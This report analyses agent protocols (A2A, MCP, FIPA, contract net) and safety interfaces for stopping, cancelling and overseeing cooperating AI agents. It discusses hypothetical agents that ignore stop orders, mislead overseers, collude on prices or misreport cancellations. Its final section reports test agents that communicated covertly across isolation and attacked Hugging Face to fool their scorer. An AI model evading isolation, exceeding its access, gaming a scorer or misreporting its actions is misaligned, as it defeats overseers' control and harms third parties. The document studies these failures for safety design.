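# Standard protocols and safety interfaces for cooperating AI agents

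## Cooperating agents, protocols and standards

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with some independence. For example, a program that compares hotels in Vienna, picks one and books it is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists them is not. Companies usually build an agent for one kind of work. A draft posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, traces the need for cooperation to this specialisation, because a user eventually wants something the agent was not tuned to do and it has to call an agent that was. Often another company runs that second agent. The *use case* document from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Community Group gives the example of a hotel whose agent provides bookings to guests' personal agents.

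For AI agents to work together, their makers need a cooperative protocol, which is a set of agreed messages and rules that agents use to find one another, divide work, make commitments and settle conflicts. The people responsible for the agents also need a safety interface, a standard set of signals and controls for inspecting, approving, correcting and stopping them. Commercial products already use cooperative protocols, but safety interfaces are much less settled.

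### A trip and a change of mind

Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to book a business trip. The travel agent hands the flight to a flight agent and the room to a hotel agent, and each calls a payment tool to charge the user's card. Partway through, the user asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight.

Proponents of a new IETF working group presented this order at a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026 as an example of a cancellation that has to pass through several parties and hand-overs, according to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). They argued that ordinary web connections do not handle such a cancellation well. HTTP does not retain session state between requests, and WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot close one part of an exchange while the rest continues. Some participants doubted that this required a new protocol, since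 the programs at either end might handle it themselves. The slides for the same session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), contain a harder version, in which the user cuts a three-city trip to two. The agents downstream then have to work out which cities the user first asked for, which flights and hotels they have already booked, whether anyone has paid and whether anyone owes a refund.

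The **principal** is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. On a business trip, this could be the traveller or the employer who pays, and the two may want different hotels. The **overseer** is the person authorised to watch, approve, correct or stop agents. This may be the traveller, or a travel manager at the employer who has never messaged the agent.

The travel agent is an **orchestrator**, an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. A **delegation chain** is the series of hand-overs from a principal through one or more agents to the tool that acts. The trip has two delegation chains. One runs from the user through the travel agent and the hotel agent to a payment tool, and the other runs through the flight agent. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) defines a tool as an external service that an agent invokes to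 retrieve data or perform an operation; it need not be an agent.

An **effect** is a change in the outside world that the agent cannot undo alone, such as a payment or a sent message. Searching for rooms is not an effect, and neither is holding a room if the hotel agent can release the hold alone. Charging a card is an effect because getting the money back takes the cooperation of the hotel and the payment company. Cancelling the hotel before the charge therefore only requires the hotel agent to stop, while cancelling afterwards requires it to start a refund, which may carry a fee or fail.

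The meaning of "agent" is still disputed. The draft charter in the Vienna slides describes an agent as an autonomous, adaptive system that uses AI models to complete a specific task. Reddy and colleagues use similar wording in their introduction, but their glossary omits the AI model and requires only software that perceives its environment, keeps internal state and acts towards specified goals, which arguably includes a nightly backup program. Several people in Vienna complained that the term was unclear. This matters to drafters because the definition determines which products must have a stop control. The same glossary defines the user as the human who submits a task but has no entry for an overseer, so a standard built on it would have no term for the travel manager.

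### What MCP and A2A do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines MCP as an open protocol that connects applications built on large language models, such as agents, to outside data sources and tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that the owner of a data source or tool puts an MCP server in front of it, and the AI application connects to that server as a client. In the trip example, a payment company might run an MCP server with a "charge card" operation that the hotel agent calls. The agent still decides whether and when to charge the card. The current version, released on 28 July 2026, has a simpler design based on separate requests and responses. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the development kits a month,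 though automated software builds probably inflate that count.

Agent2Agent (A2A) covers an earlier step, where one agent hands work to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) dates the first stable version to 12 March 2026 and the project's move into the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also houses MCP, to 17 August. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and follows its progress. The travel agent could use A2A to give the room booking to a hotel agent it had never dealt with. Before A2A, developers had to write new integration code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in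 Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, not all of which necessarily have working deployments.

A hotel agent can therefore receive its work over A2A and carry it out over MCP. Other protocols are in development. Meta and the software company Sierra are working on a Personal Agent Protocol for agents that deal with businesses on consumers' behalf, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the partners. The partners had not yet published a first specification when The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reported on it. A safety standard tied to one protocol's messages could quickly become outdated.

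MCP and A2A mainly cover messages between programs. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion piece, sees little need for a standard between person and agent, because each agent has its own way of dealing with its user. But it also asks how to keep humans in the loop, and calls for the user to confirm any payment. The Vienna draft charter excludes user interface design but includes user confirmation at the protocol level. A safety interface can be divided the same way, with each company designing its own stop button and the standard specifying the message it sends and the response it must receive.

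### Where each company's control ends

One of the Vienna slides divides agents and tools among Domains A, B and C. A domain here is the set of machines and accounts that one organisation controls. The same layout for the trip might look like this.

| Party | What it runs | What it can see | What it can stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Nothing | Whatever the travel agent displays | Nothing directly; the user can instruct the travel agent or ask the bank to block the card |
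| Travel company | The travel agent | The user's request, the two tasks it handed out and their reported progress | The travel agent |
| Flight-booking company | The flight agent | The flight task and the tools its agent calls | The flight agent's work, up to the payment |
| Hotel-booking company | The hotel agent | The hotel task and the tools its agent calls | The hotel agent's work, up to the payment |
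| Payment company | The payment tool | Each charge, its payee and the credential behind it | A charge it has not yet made |

No row covers the whole trip. This is partly deliberate, because A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Ghumare explains that the caller gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies have good reason to want this, since a hotel seller will not open its pricing logic to every travel company that sends it a booking. But when the travel company sees that the task is in progress, it cannot tell from that alone whether the charge has gone out.

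Further delegation reduces visibility even more. Reddy and colleagues describe a pattern in which any agent that receives part of a task may pass it on without going through the agent that took the original request. If the hotel agent hands the room search to a fourth company's agent, the travel company may never learn the fourth company's name. The draft's requirements for such chains would let every agent down the line identify whoever first authorised the task, but they do not include giving the originator a list of everyone now working on it.

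Each company's control also stops at its own systems. The travel company can shut down its own agent in a second, but the hotel agent will keep following instructions that still look valid, and the one program that could have forwarded the cancellation is gone. The travel company can send the hotel agent a cancellation request, but the hotel company's software determines whether anything happens. The payment company can refuse a charge, but an ordinary charge doesn't show that it is for the half of the trip the user no longer wants. If the bank blocks the card, the user may lose the flight as well.

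### Interruptibility and corrigibility

People discussing how to stop AI systems often conflate interruptibility and corrigibility. **Interruptibility** means that authorised people can halt a system safely at any point. It is a property of the whole system, including the agents, tools, connections, credentials and people on duty. **Corrigibility** is a single agent's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers, and it depends largely on how developers trained the agent's underlying model.

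The trip can have corrigible agents without being interruptible, or the reverse. Suppose both booking agents would stop at once on receiving a stop order (an authorised instruction to pause, cancel or end an agent's work), but the travel agent crashes before forwarding it. The hotel still charges the card, even though every agent is corrigible. Now suppose the hotel agent ignores the order and keeps trying to book, but the payment company has already withdrawn the agent's credential. The charge fails, so people have interrupted the agent as far as payments go, even though it is not corrigible.

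The word "safely" matters in the first definition. If the hotel company cuts off its agent between the payment and the confirmation, the user has paid for a room that isn't reserved. A system that people can switch off only by leaving transactions half-finished like this is not fully interruptible, no matter how quickly it stops.

A drafter also needs different evidence for interruptibility and corrigibility. To check interruptibility, a tester can send a stop order at many points in a booking and record which effects still occur. Corrigibility is harder to observe, because an agent that stops in every test might still behave differently when stopping would prevent it from achieving its goal, or might stop on request while misleading its overseer about what it had done. Researchers have tried to define corrigibility formally, and the difficulties they met limit what a standard can demand.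 The Vienna draft charter includes ending sessions among its protocol's tasks but rules out any standard for agent behaviour, decision-making or planning. A group working under that charter could therefore contribute to interruptibility but would leave corrigibility to others.

### Four kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" for documents that differ greatly in authority. For example, a rule might require an agent to acknowledge a cancellation within five seconds of receiving it. The consequences for a company that ignores this rule depend on who wrote it.

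The maintainers of a software project write an **open-source specification** in public, under a licence that lets others use the text. MCP and A2A are examples. The MCP specification uses capitalised words such as MUST with fixed meanings, but they bind only developers who want to claim compatibility. The specification's influence comes from how many others have adopted it. Moving a specification to a foundation changes who decides on amendments but adds no legal force. A2A Protocol presents its own move as protection against control by one vendor.

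A **consensus standard** comes from a body whose procedures let interested parties object and require the group to address their objections before it publishes. The IETF does this through open mailing lists and meetings, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) through national delegations. According to the IETF opinion piece, consensus standards usually spread further than one vendor's work, though MCP, which began with one vendor, has spread very fast. Following a consensus standard is voluntary unless a contract or purchasing rule requires it. Not every IETF document is a consensus standard. Reddy and colleagues' text is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires after six months at most, in this case on 23 November 2026. The Vienna meeting only gauged support for setting up a working group, and participants favoured one but not the scope as drafted.

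A public agency writes **government guidance**, often after inviting comments, and decides the final text. An example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that ignored the five-second rule in such a document would not break the law by that alone, but it might have to justify its decision if a court or an insurer used the guidance as a measure of reasonable care.

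A **harmonised standard** is a European standard drafted at the European Commission's request by one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI). Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may still choose a design that doesn't follow the five-second rule, but it then has to demonstrate that the design satisfies the law.

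## Checking what today's agent protocols provide

### A checklist from the Singapore Consensus

A drafter looking for gaps in MCP and A2A first needs a list of what they should contain. One source is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The evidence behind them comes mostly from developers' own publications and government frameworks, so it shows what many organisations recommend rather than what works. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

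Three of the ten principles (validated deployment, adversarial resilience and runtime assurance) concern how a company tests, hardens and monitors its own agents, so messages between companies can do little to support them. The table covers the other seven. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the principles were written for developers and deployers, not protocol designers.

| Principle | Meaning | What to look for in a protocol |
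|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs, and getting more takes explicit permission | A way to state and limit permissions |
| Traceable identity | Others can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation | A verifiable identity for each agent; the principal's identity at every hand-over |
| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did | An identifier that links records across companies; a record of actions |
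| Multi-agent stability | Interactions between agents do not turn one fault into many | A limit on further delegation |
| Interruptibility | People can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls | A list of running tasks; orders to cancel, pause and redirect; no new effects after a stop; a report of effects already made |
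| Legibility | People can understand an agent's plan and choices | A plain reason for each question put to a person |
| Human oversight | People decide at set points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is | An approval gate; evidence that a person answered |

Interruptibility here includes reversing what the agent did. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the execution environment responsible for the reversal, but on the trip several companies each control part of that environment. A protocol can't refund a payment, but it can carry the report of the payment that anyone arranging the refund would need.

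### A2A's cards and tasks

Before the travel agent sends any work, it reads the hotel agent's Agent Card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a published copy of the version 1 interface, requires the card to give the agent's name, description, version, capabilities and skills, and at least one address. The name of the company behind the agent is optional, and so is a digital signature proving that nobody has altered the card. Cards can also list the permissions a caller needs, for the whole agent or for a single skill. A permission such as "book rooms" might keep the travel agent out of other guests' records, but A2A has no standard field that limits the travel agent to booking one room under €500.

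The travel agent then sends a message, and the hotel agent normally replies with a task, which is A2A's unit of work and has its own ID. Every message has the role "user" if the calling program sent it, or "agent" if the called agent did. The traveller's own words and something the travel agent made up would therefore both be labelled "user". No standard field names the principal, although the companies could put a name in the free-form metadata or infer one from the login credential.

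A task can be in one of nine states. Submitted means that the hotel agent has accepted the task, and working means that it is carrying it out. Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final. Unspecified means that the task's state is unknown. The other two states are interruptions, in which the hotel agent is waiting for something from outside. "Input required" means that it needs an answer from the user, and Google Cloud describes "auth required" as a need for authentication. No state shows whether the card charge has gone out. Even a rejected task may have had effects, because an agent may reject a task after starting it.

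An approval gate could use A2A's interrupted states, but the hotel agent decides when to enter them, and the interface doesn't require it to do so before a payment. The travel agent cannot put the task into either state, and A2A has no separate pause operation. The travel agent can send further instructions to a running task, but the hotel agent might not accept them.

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also seems to contain a contradiction that affects stopping. One passage requires the send operation to return immediately, but another makes it wait by default until the task ends or reaches an interrupted state. If it waits, the travel agent might not receive the task ID, which it needs to cancel, until the booking is over. A client can avoid this by setting `returnImmediately` or by opening a stream of updates, where the task comes first. The hotel agent may also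 reply with a plain message instead of creating a task, which leaves nothing to cancel. A safety standard could close both gaps by requiring an immediate task ID for any work that may cause an effect.

ListTasks returns the tasks at one agent that the caller is allowed to see, up to 100 per page, and every A2A implementation must support it. If the travel agent crashes, it can restart, ask the hotel agent which tasks are still running and cancel each one by ID. But A2A has no single command that cancels every task, and a new task can start while the travel agent is still going through the pages. The list also covers only one agent. If the hotel agent has passed the room search to a fourth company, that task is on the fourth company's list, which the hotel agent can read but the travel agent probably cannot. Tasks at one agent can share a context ID, but A2A Protocol advises clients against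 supplying their own unless they know how the agent will treat it. The flight agent and the hotel agent would therefore normally generate different context IDs, leaving no shared ID for the whole trip.

An audit also has to name the protocol version. Agentic AI Foundation lists name changes for several methods and states between versions 0.3 and 1.0, and an agent must treat a request without a version number as 0.3.

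### What a successful cancel promises

To cancel the room, the travel agent sends CancelTask with the task's ID. The hotel agent must then try to cancel the task, but A2A Protocol states that "success is not guaranteed", since the task may have finished or reached a stage where the agent does not support cancelling. The hotel agent replies with the updated task. If the attempt succeeded, the task's state is "cancelled", which Google Cloud defines as cancelled before completion. This state is final, so the hotel agent accepts no more messages on the task and closes any open stream. Google Cloud's *Method*, another interface description that appears to predate version 1.0, tells the client to expect "no more task updates" if the agent supports cancelling.

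That statement covers only messages, and a payment can still go through after the messages stop. A hotel booking isn't complete until the hotel confirms the room, so the hotel agent can charge the card, receive the cancellation and then accurately report that it cancelled the task before completion. Nothing requires it to mention the charge. If the charge clears a minute later, the hotel agent can't report it through the closed task, and the travel agent has to open a new one to ask about a refund.

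The travel manager, who oversees the trip but did not create the task, also cannot tell what a "not found" error means when trying to cancel the booking. To avoid leaking information, agents should return the same error for a task that doesn't exist and for one the caller isn't allowed to see. An agent may also return it for a repeated cancellation if it has already cancelled the task and deleted the record. The error could therefore mean that the task has already been cancelled or that the manager's account lacks permission to access it.

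### Overseeing an opaque agent

A2A's designers chose opacity, which conflicts with some of the checklist. Legibility as Bengio and colleagues define it covers planning logic, tool selections and intermediate reasoning, all of which A2A lets the hotel company keep private. A safety interface for this trip doesn't need most of these. The travel company needs to know that the hotel agent charged €420 to the card at 14:02, but not how it ranked the rooms. The hotel company reveals few trade secrets by reporting the charge to the customer's own agent.

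A drafter could add such a report through A2A's extension mechanism. An agent can mark an extension as required on its card, and it must then refuse clients that don't support it. A travel company that wants an effects report is the client, so it can't require the extension and can only ask for it or choose a hotel agent that offers it. Even then, the travel company would be relying on the hotel company's word. To check it, the travel company would need a record from someone else, such as the payment company.

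### MCP requests and the approval prompt

In the current revision of MCP, each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the payment company's server can handle it. In earlier revisions, the client first opened a session, which tied its calls together. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues its own handle, such as a booking number, and the client passes it back as an ordinary argument.

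According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, if the connection breaks while the client is waiting for a result, the client must resend the request as a new request with a new ID. If the request was for a payment, the server may already have charged the card, and the user could pay twice unless the request also carries a booking number that the server recognises.

The revision also helps overseers by requiring each HTTP request to name its method and tool in the headers. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match, so the hotel company can use a gateway between its agent and the payment tool to block every "charge card" call without reading the body. This is arguably the closest either protocol comes to a control the agent can't alter, although each company can install such a gateway only on its own traffic.

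The approval prompt works differently from before. A server that needed an answer used to open its own request to the client in the middle of a call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) no longer permits that. The server now has to end its turn and return, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python developers, explains. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate in May, it illustrated the exchange with a server that was about to delete some files:

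1. The client calls the delete tool.
2. The server returns an `InputRequiredResult`, which contains the question "Delete 3 files?", the form of the answer (yes or no) and a token that records where the server had got to.
3. The client puts the question to the user.
4. The client sends the original call again, with the answer and the token.
5. Any copy of the server reads the token and finishes the job.

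If the user never answers, the second call never arrives and the files stay where they are. This is a good default for an approval gate, provided the server asks before it acts. However, the token contains the names of the three files while the user sees only the number of files, so someone could approve the deletion without knowing which files would go. The token is also ordinary encoded text, so a client could change the names between the question and the answer. A server that relies on the token for approvals therefore needs to sign it or check it against its own records.

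Developers should follow the final specification rather than the announcement. The announcement marks results that need more input as `inputRequired`, while the final text uses `input_required`, and a client that looks for the wrong spelling could miss the prompt. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires every question to the user to include a readable message explaining why the server needs the interaction. But asking is optional, so a payment server that never asks still conforms.

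### Cancelling and finding MCP tasks

MCP has an optional extension called Tasks for tool calls that take too long to answer immediately. The server can reply with a task ID, which the client uses to check progress. The client declares that it supports the extension, and the server decides which calls become tasks. The extension is versioned separately from MCP, so a standard that refers to it should cite the extension's own version.

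In the Model Context Protocol's accepted design, a server that receives `tasks/cancel` from a client must acknowledge the request with an empty result, but it need not stop the work. The task may stay in the "working" state and may still complete. The client may delete everything it knows about the task as soon as it has sent the request. Both sides can therefore follow the design without anyone checking whether, for example, a charge went through. A safety standard would have to require the client to keep checking until the task reaches a final state.

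The final state "failed" covers only errors in the underlying message exchange, so if the bank declines the card and the payment tool returns an ordinary error result, the task counts as "completed". A travel manager whose screen showed only the state would think the payment had succeeded.

An earlier, experimental version of Tasks had a `tasks/list` method, which the maintainers removed for a security reason. A server should show each client only that client's tasks, but many servers cannot identify which requests come from the same caller, and the protocol no longer has sessions, which were the only fallback. On such servers, any client that knows a task's ID can access that task, so listing the IDs would give clients access to each other's tasks.

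The removal protects users from one another but makes it harder to stop every task at once, because the hotel company needs each running task's ID to cancel it. The design recommends that clients save IDs to durable storage but doesn't require it. If the hotel agent crashes before saving one, the charge continues and the company can't find it with any MCP message. A separate emergency-stop program would have the same problem even when the agent is healthy, because the server gave the IDs to the agent, not to that program. Subscribing to status updates doesn't help, since the subscriber has to supply the IDs. A drafter could require each company to keep a register of task IDs that its overseer can read, or require servers that authenticate their callers to provide a task list, as A2A does.

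MCP does better at linking records. Its final revision documents standard names for trace identifiers, which programs copy from one request to the next so that their logs can be matched afterwards. An engineer could use them to follow a single booking from the hotel agent to the payment server and on to whatever that server calls. This is a convention, though, and it works only if every program copies the identifier and the companies share the matching logs. A2A's published interface has no trace field. Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent. On this trip that is the travel company, which can't see the hotel agent's MCP calls.

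### The trip, message by message

Suppose the travel agent has already given the flight to the flight agent as a separate A2A task. The hotel booking might then go as follows:

1. The travel agent reads the hotel agent's card and sends it a message asking for a room in Vienna. The hotel agent returns an A2A task in the working state.
2. The hotel agent finds a room and calls the payment company's "charge card" tool over MCP, with the amount and a booking number.
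3. The payment server returns an `InputRequiredResult` with the question "Charge €420?"
4. The hotel agent has no direct line to the user, so it moves its A2A task to "input required" and copies the question into the status message.
5. The travel agent shows the question to the user, who agrees. It sends the answer to the hotel agent with the task's ID.
6. The hotel agent repeats the MCP call with the answer and the token. The payment server starts the charge and returns an MCP task.
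7. The user changes plans, and the travel agent sends CancelTask for the hotel booking.
8. The hotel agent sends `tasks/cancel` to the payment server, which acknowledges it.
9. The hotel agent marks the booking as cancelled and closes the stream. The travel agent tells the user that it has cancelled the hotel.
10. The charge, already on its way to the bank, goes through. The hotel agent has stopped checking, so nobody tells the user.

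Every message in this sequence is compatible with the two specifications. The flight stays booked because cancelling one task doesn't affect the other, so the protocols can express "cancel the hotel but keep the flight" if the orchestrator has made them separate tasks. However, the user has still lost the money. A2A allows the hotel agent to wait for the payment task to end before it reports a cancellation, but doesn't require it to.

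Steps 4 and 5 also show how an approval can become unreliable as it is relayed. The payment server receives a "yes" with no evidence of who gave it. MCP is designed for the client to ask a user, but here the client is another company's agent, which could have answered the question itself or reworded it before passing it on.

### Requirements met, optional and absent

In the table, "met" means every conforming implementation must provide the item. "Optional" means the protocol defines a way to provide it, but implementers may leave it out. "Absent" means the core protocol and its Tasks extension have no standard message or field for it. Companies can add some absent items through extensions or metadata if both sides agree on the format.

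| Requirement | A2A 1.0 | MCP 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| State and limit permissions | Optional: by agent or skill, not by individual booking | Optional: through login credentials |
| Verifiable identity for each agent | Optional: signed card | Optional: through login credentials |
| Principal's identity at every hand-over | Absent | Absent: credentials can show it for one connection |
| Identifier linking records across companies | Absent | Optional: trace identifiers |
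| Record of actions taken | Absent: task history holds messages | Absent |
| Limit on further delegation | Absent | Absent |
| List of running tasks | Met: one agent at a time, and only tasks the caller may see | Absent: removed in this revision |
| Way to request cancellation | Met | Optional: Tasks extension |
| No new effects after a successful cancel | Absent | Absent |
| Report of effects already made | Absent | Absent |
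| Order to pause | Absent | Absent |
| Order to redirect running work | Optional: the agent may accept new messages | Absent: the client can only answer the server's questions |
| Plain reason for each question to a person | Optional: status message | Met |
| Approval gate before an effect | Optional: the agent decides when to ask | Optional: the server decides when to ask |
| Evidence that a person answered | Absent | Absent |

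## Specifying how agents divide work and settle conflicts

A2A can carry the hotel request and reports of its progress, but neither A2A nor MCP has a standard way to specify what the hotel agent has promised, when the promise expires or which agent gives way if two want the same room. A cooperative protocol must cover these points, because someone who cancels a booking needs to know what each party had committed to.

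### The task contract

A2A agent cards list an agent's skills. A travel agent choosing among hotel agents also needs information on their limits, such as whether they can hold a room without paying, cancel after paying or pass work to other agents. If a hotel agent can't hold rooms, it has to charge the traveller's payment card to secure one, so the traveller has to give approval earlier.

The two agents then need a task contract, which records the terms both accept before work starts. A contract for three nights in Vienna might contain the following terms.

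| Term | Hotel booking |
|---|---|
| Task | One room in central Vienna, 9 to 12 November |
| Price limit | €650, taxes included |
| Deadline | 15:30 today; the hotel agent may not start a charge after that |
| Acceptance test | The hotel's reservation system shows a booking in the traveller's name for those dates |
| Further delegation | Allowed for searching, not for paying |
| Release | Either side may withdraw before payment, on agreed terms; the hotel's refund rules apply afterwards |
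| Report | Amount, time and payee of every charge, even if the task fails |
| Disputes | A named person at each company; no new charges until they settle it |

Under A2A, the hotel agent decides when to mark its own task completed. The acceptance test should therefore use a source the travel agent can check independently, here the hotel's reservation system. The hotel agent also needs a way to hand the task back. If Vienna has no rooms under €650, it should be able to give "not possible" as a valid final report without penalty.

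The acceptance test won't settle every disagreement. Suppose the hotel agent books the right dates at a hotel 6 km from the cathedral and reports that this is central. The two agents could exchange messages about the word "central" for a long time without agreeing, so the contract should send both agents' records to the named people. It should also set a default in case neither replies, such as cancelling the room while it is still refundable.

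### Three bids for a room

The travel agent can find a contractor by asking for bids. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a procedure for this and demonstrated it in a simulated network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic. The program that has a task is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. These roles apply to one task at a time, so a contractor can divide its task and become the manager of the parts. For the hotel, the procedure goes as follows:

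1. The travel agent announces the task. Smith's announcement has four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline for bids.
2. Each hotel agent checks whether it qualifies, compares the task with others on offer and decides whether to bid.
3. Three hotel agents bid €590, €620 and €640.
4. The travel agent awards the task to one of them. It may do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
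5. The winner books the room and reports the result.

The travel agent can compare the bids only on the information it requested. Suppose the €590 rate is non-refundable, the €620 rate is refundable until two days before arrival, and the €640 rate is refundable until the day of arrival. The first bid costs €590 whether or not the traveller goes. If *p* is the probability that the traveller cancels in time for a refund, the second costs €620 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than €590 when *p* is above 30/620 (about 4.8%). A travel agent that asked only for prices would choose the €590 room even then.

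### When the winner fails or the traveller withdraws

Suppose the travel agent awards the task to the €590 bidder at 15:00 and learns ten minutes later that the hotel has sold the room. If the other bids are still valid, it can take the €620 room and the traveller pays €30 more. But a losing bidder has no reason to hold a room for a customer who chose someone else, so each bid needs an expiry time. A later expiry gives the traveller more protection, but the hotel must hold the room longer and will probably charge for that.

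Recovery is harder when the winning hotel agent stops responding, because it may have crashed before or after charging the card. If the travel agent immediately awards the task to the second bidder, the traveller could end up with two rooms and €1,210 in charges. The contract's 15:30 deadline reduces this risk because the first hotel agent is not allowed to start a charge after that time. The travel agent still has to allow for small clock differences and ask the payment company about any charge that began just before 15:30.

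Smith's manager and contractors worked on a shared problem, so he had little need for penalties. But a hotel agent working for another company might drop the booking if someone else offered more for the room. In a 1995 extension of the contract net, contractors agreed in advance what they would pay if they could not do the task. A €30 penalty would cover the difference between the first and second bids, but it wouldn't stop a hotel agent from accepting an offer €50 higher.

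The traveller may also withdraw the request. If the traveller does so before the award, the travel agent cancels its announcement and the bidders release any rooms they were holding, at no cost to the traveller. Between the award and the payment, the winner has to stop and confirm that it has charged nothing. After the payment, the €590 bidder can refuse a refund.

### KQML and FIPA

Researchers tried to standardise conversations between agents long before language models. In the early 1990s, a US government-funded project developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which labelled each message with what the sender was doing, such as asking or telling. The idea came from speech-act theory in philosophy, which treats some statements as actions. For example, saying "I promise to pay" is making a promise. KQML had no message type for promises, though, and different groups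 gave its labels different meanings.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association registered in Geneva, tried to be more exact. It issued its first call for proposals in October 1996 and planned to write specifications the following year (FIPA, 1996). By January 2000, it had 56 members from 17 countries. Its standards included a version of the contract net and gave each message type a formal meaning based on the agents' beliefs and intentions. An agent could "inform" another of a fact only if it believed the fact and did not believe the other already had a view on it. The sender intended the receiver to believe the fact too, but had no guarantee that it would. *FIPA Interaction Protocols* explains that the sender picks a message it can reasonably expect to have the desired effect.

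FIPA (1997) also planned a library of "cooperativity contracts", which would define how agents behave towards one another and reduce the number of messages they needed. The first call had produced only a few candidates, so FIPA asked for more.

FIPA's drafters had trouble with cancellation. Their "cancel" message only told the receiver that the sender no longer intended the action to happen. To stop the action, the sender had to make a separate request, which the receiver could ignore. In October 2000, editors removed the cancellable version of one protocol and added a description of the problems with cancellable protocols, according to the change history in FIPA (2000). The request protocol standardized in FIPA (2002) lets the initiator cancel at any point through a separate short exchange, in which the other agent replies that it has ended the interaction or that the cancellation failed.

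The 2002 protocol also let either agent reply that it had not understood a message. That reply could end the interaction and void the commitments made in it. On the Vienna trip, one garbled message after the payment could release the hotel agent from its duty to report the charge without reversing the charge. A task contract should therefore list the duties that continue after it ends, including reports and refunds.

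FIPA's standards were used mainly in research. Several obstacles limited their adoption, though their relative importance is unclear. Critics objected that nobody could verify that agents followed the semantics, because a tester can read an agent's messages but not its beliefs. Agents also needed a shared formal vocabulary for each subject, such as hotel rooms, before they could communicate about it. Few companies had agents that needed to deal with unfamiliar agents, and ordinary web interfaces were simpler to build.

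The objection about beliefs applies equally to language models. A standard can require a hotel agent to send "booked" only when it can produce a confirmation number, which a tester can check. It shouldn't require the agent to "sincerely believe" that it has booked the room. The other two obstacles have shrunk. Language models can understand a request for a quiet room near the conference without an agreed vocabulary, and MCP's spread suggests that companies now want such connections. FIPA's limited use is therefore weak evidence that a new standard would fail. But with free text, two models might interpret "flexible rate" differently and carry on, where an older program would have replied that it did not understand. Prices, dates and release terms should have fixed fields, and the rest can be free text.

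### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents that understand each other can still cause harm together. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues. The report divides multi-agent failures into three kinds according to the agents' incentives.

**Miscoordination** is a failure to act together despite shared goals. Suppose the company card has €1,500 left, the flight costs €950 and the room €590. The flight agent and the hotel agent each check the balance, find enough for their own booking and try to pay, and the second charge fails. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. Proponents of the new IETF group listed race conditions among the faults a session protocol should prevent. One remedy is for each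 agent to reserve the money it needs before booking. The reservation needs an owner and an expiry time so a crashed agent can't block the card indefinitely.

Conflict arises when agents' goals differ. Two travel-booking agents working for different clients might each hold four rooms as insurance, making the hotel look full. Limits on unpaid holds would help, as would a dispute process that doesn't favour whichever agent sends the most messages.

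**Collusion** is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. If the three hotel agents agreed never to bid below €620, the traveller would pay €30 more and see nothing unusual in the bids. Testing each hotel agent separately might not reveal the agreement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that harmful group behaviour may not be predictable from the properties of individual agents, and that accountability becomes hard to trace in a large group.

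Better communication helps prevent miscoordination but can make collusion easier. A protocol's drafter therefore has to consider who can see the messages as well as how agents exchange them.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal service intended for something else. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board between 8 and 13 July. It also found that about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how to fool the test's automated scorer.

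METR's investigators had the board's contents and about 1,300 records of individual agents. Their analysis relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, so the counts of particular kinds of message are estimates. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The incident therefore shows what such agents can organise, but it is weak evidence of how often commercial agents would do so.

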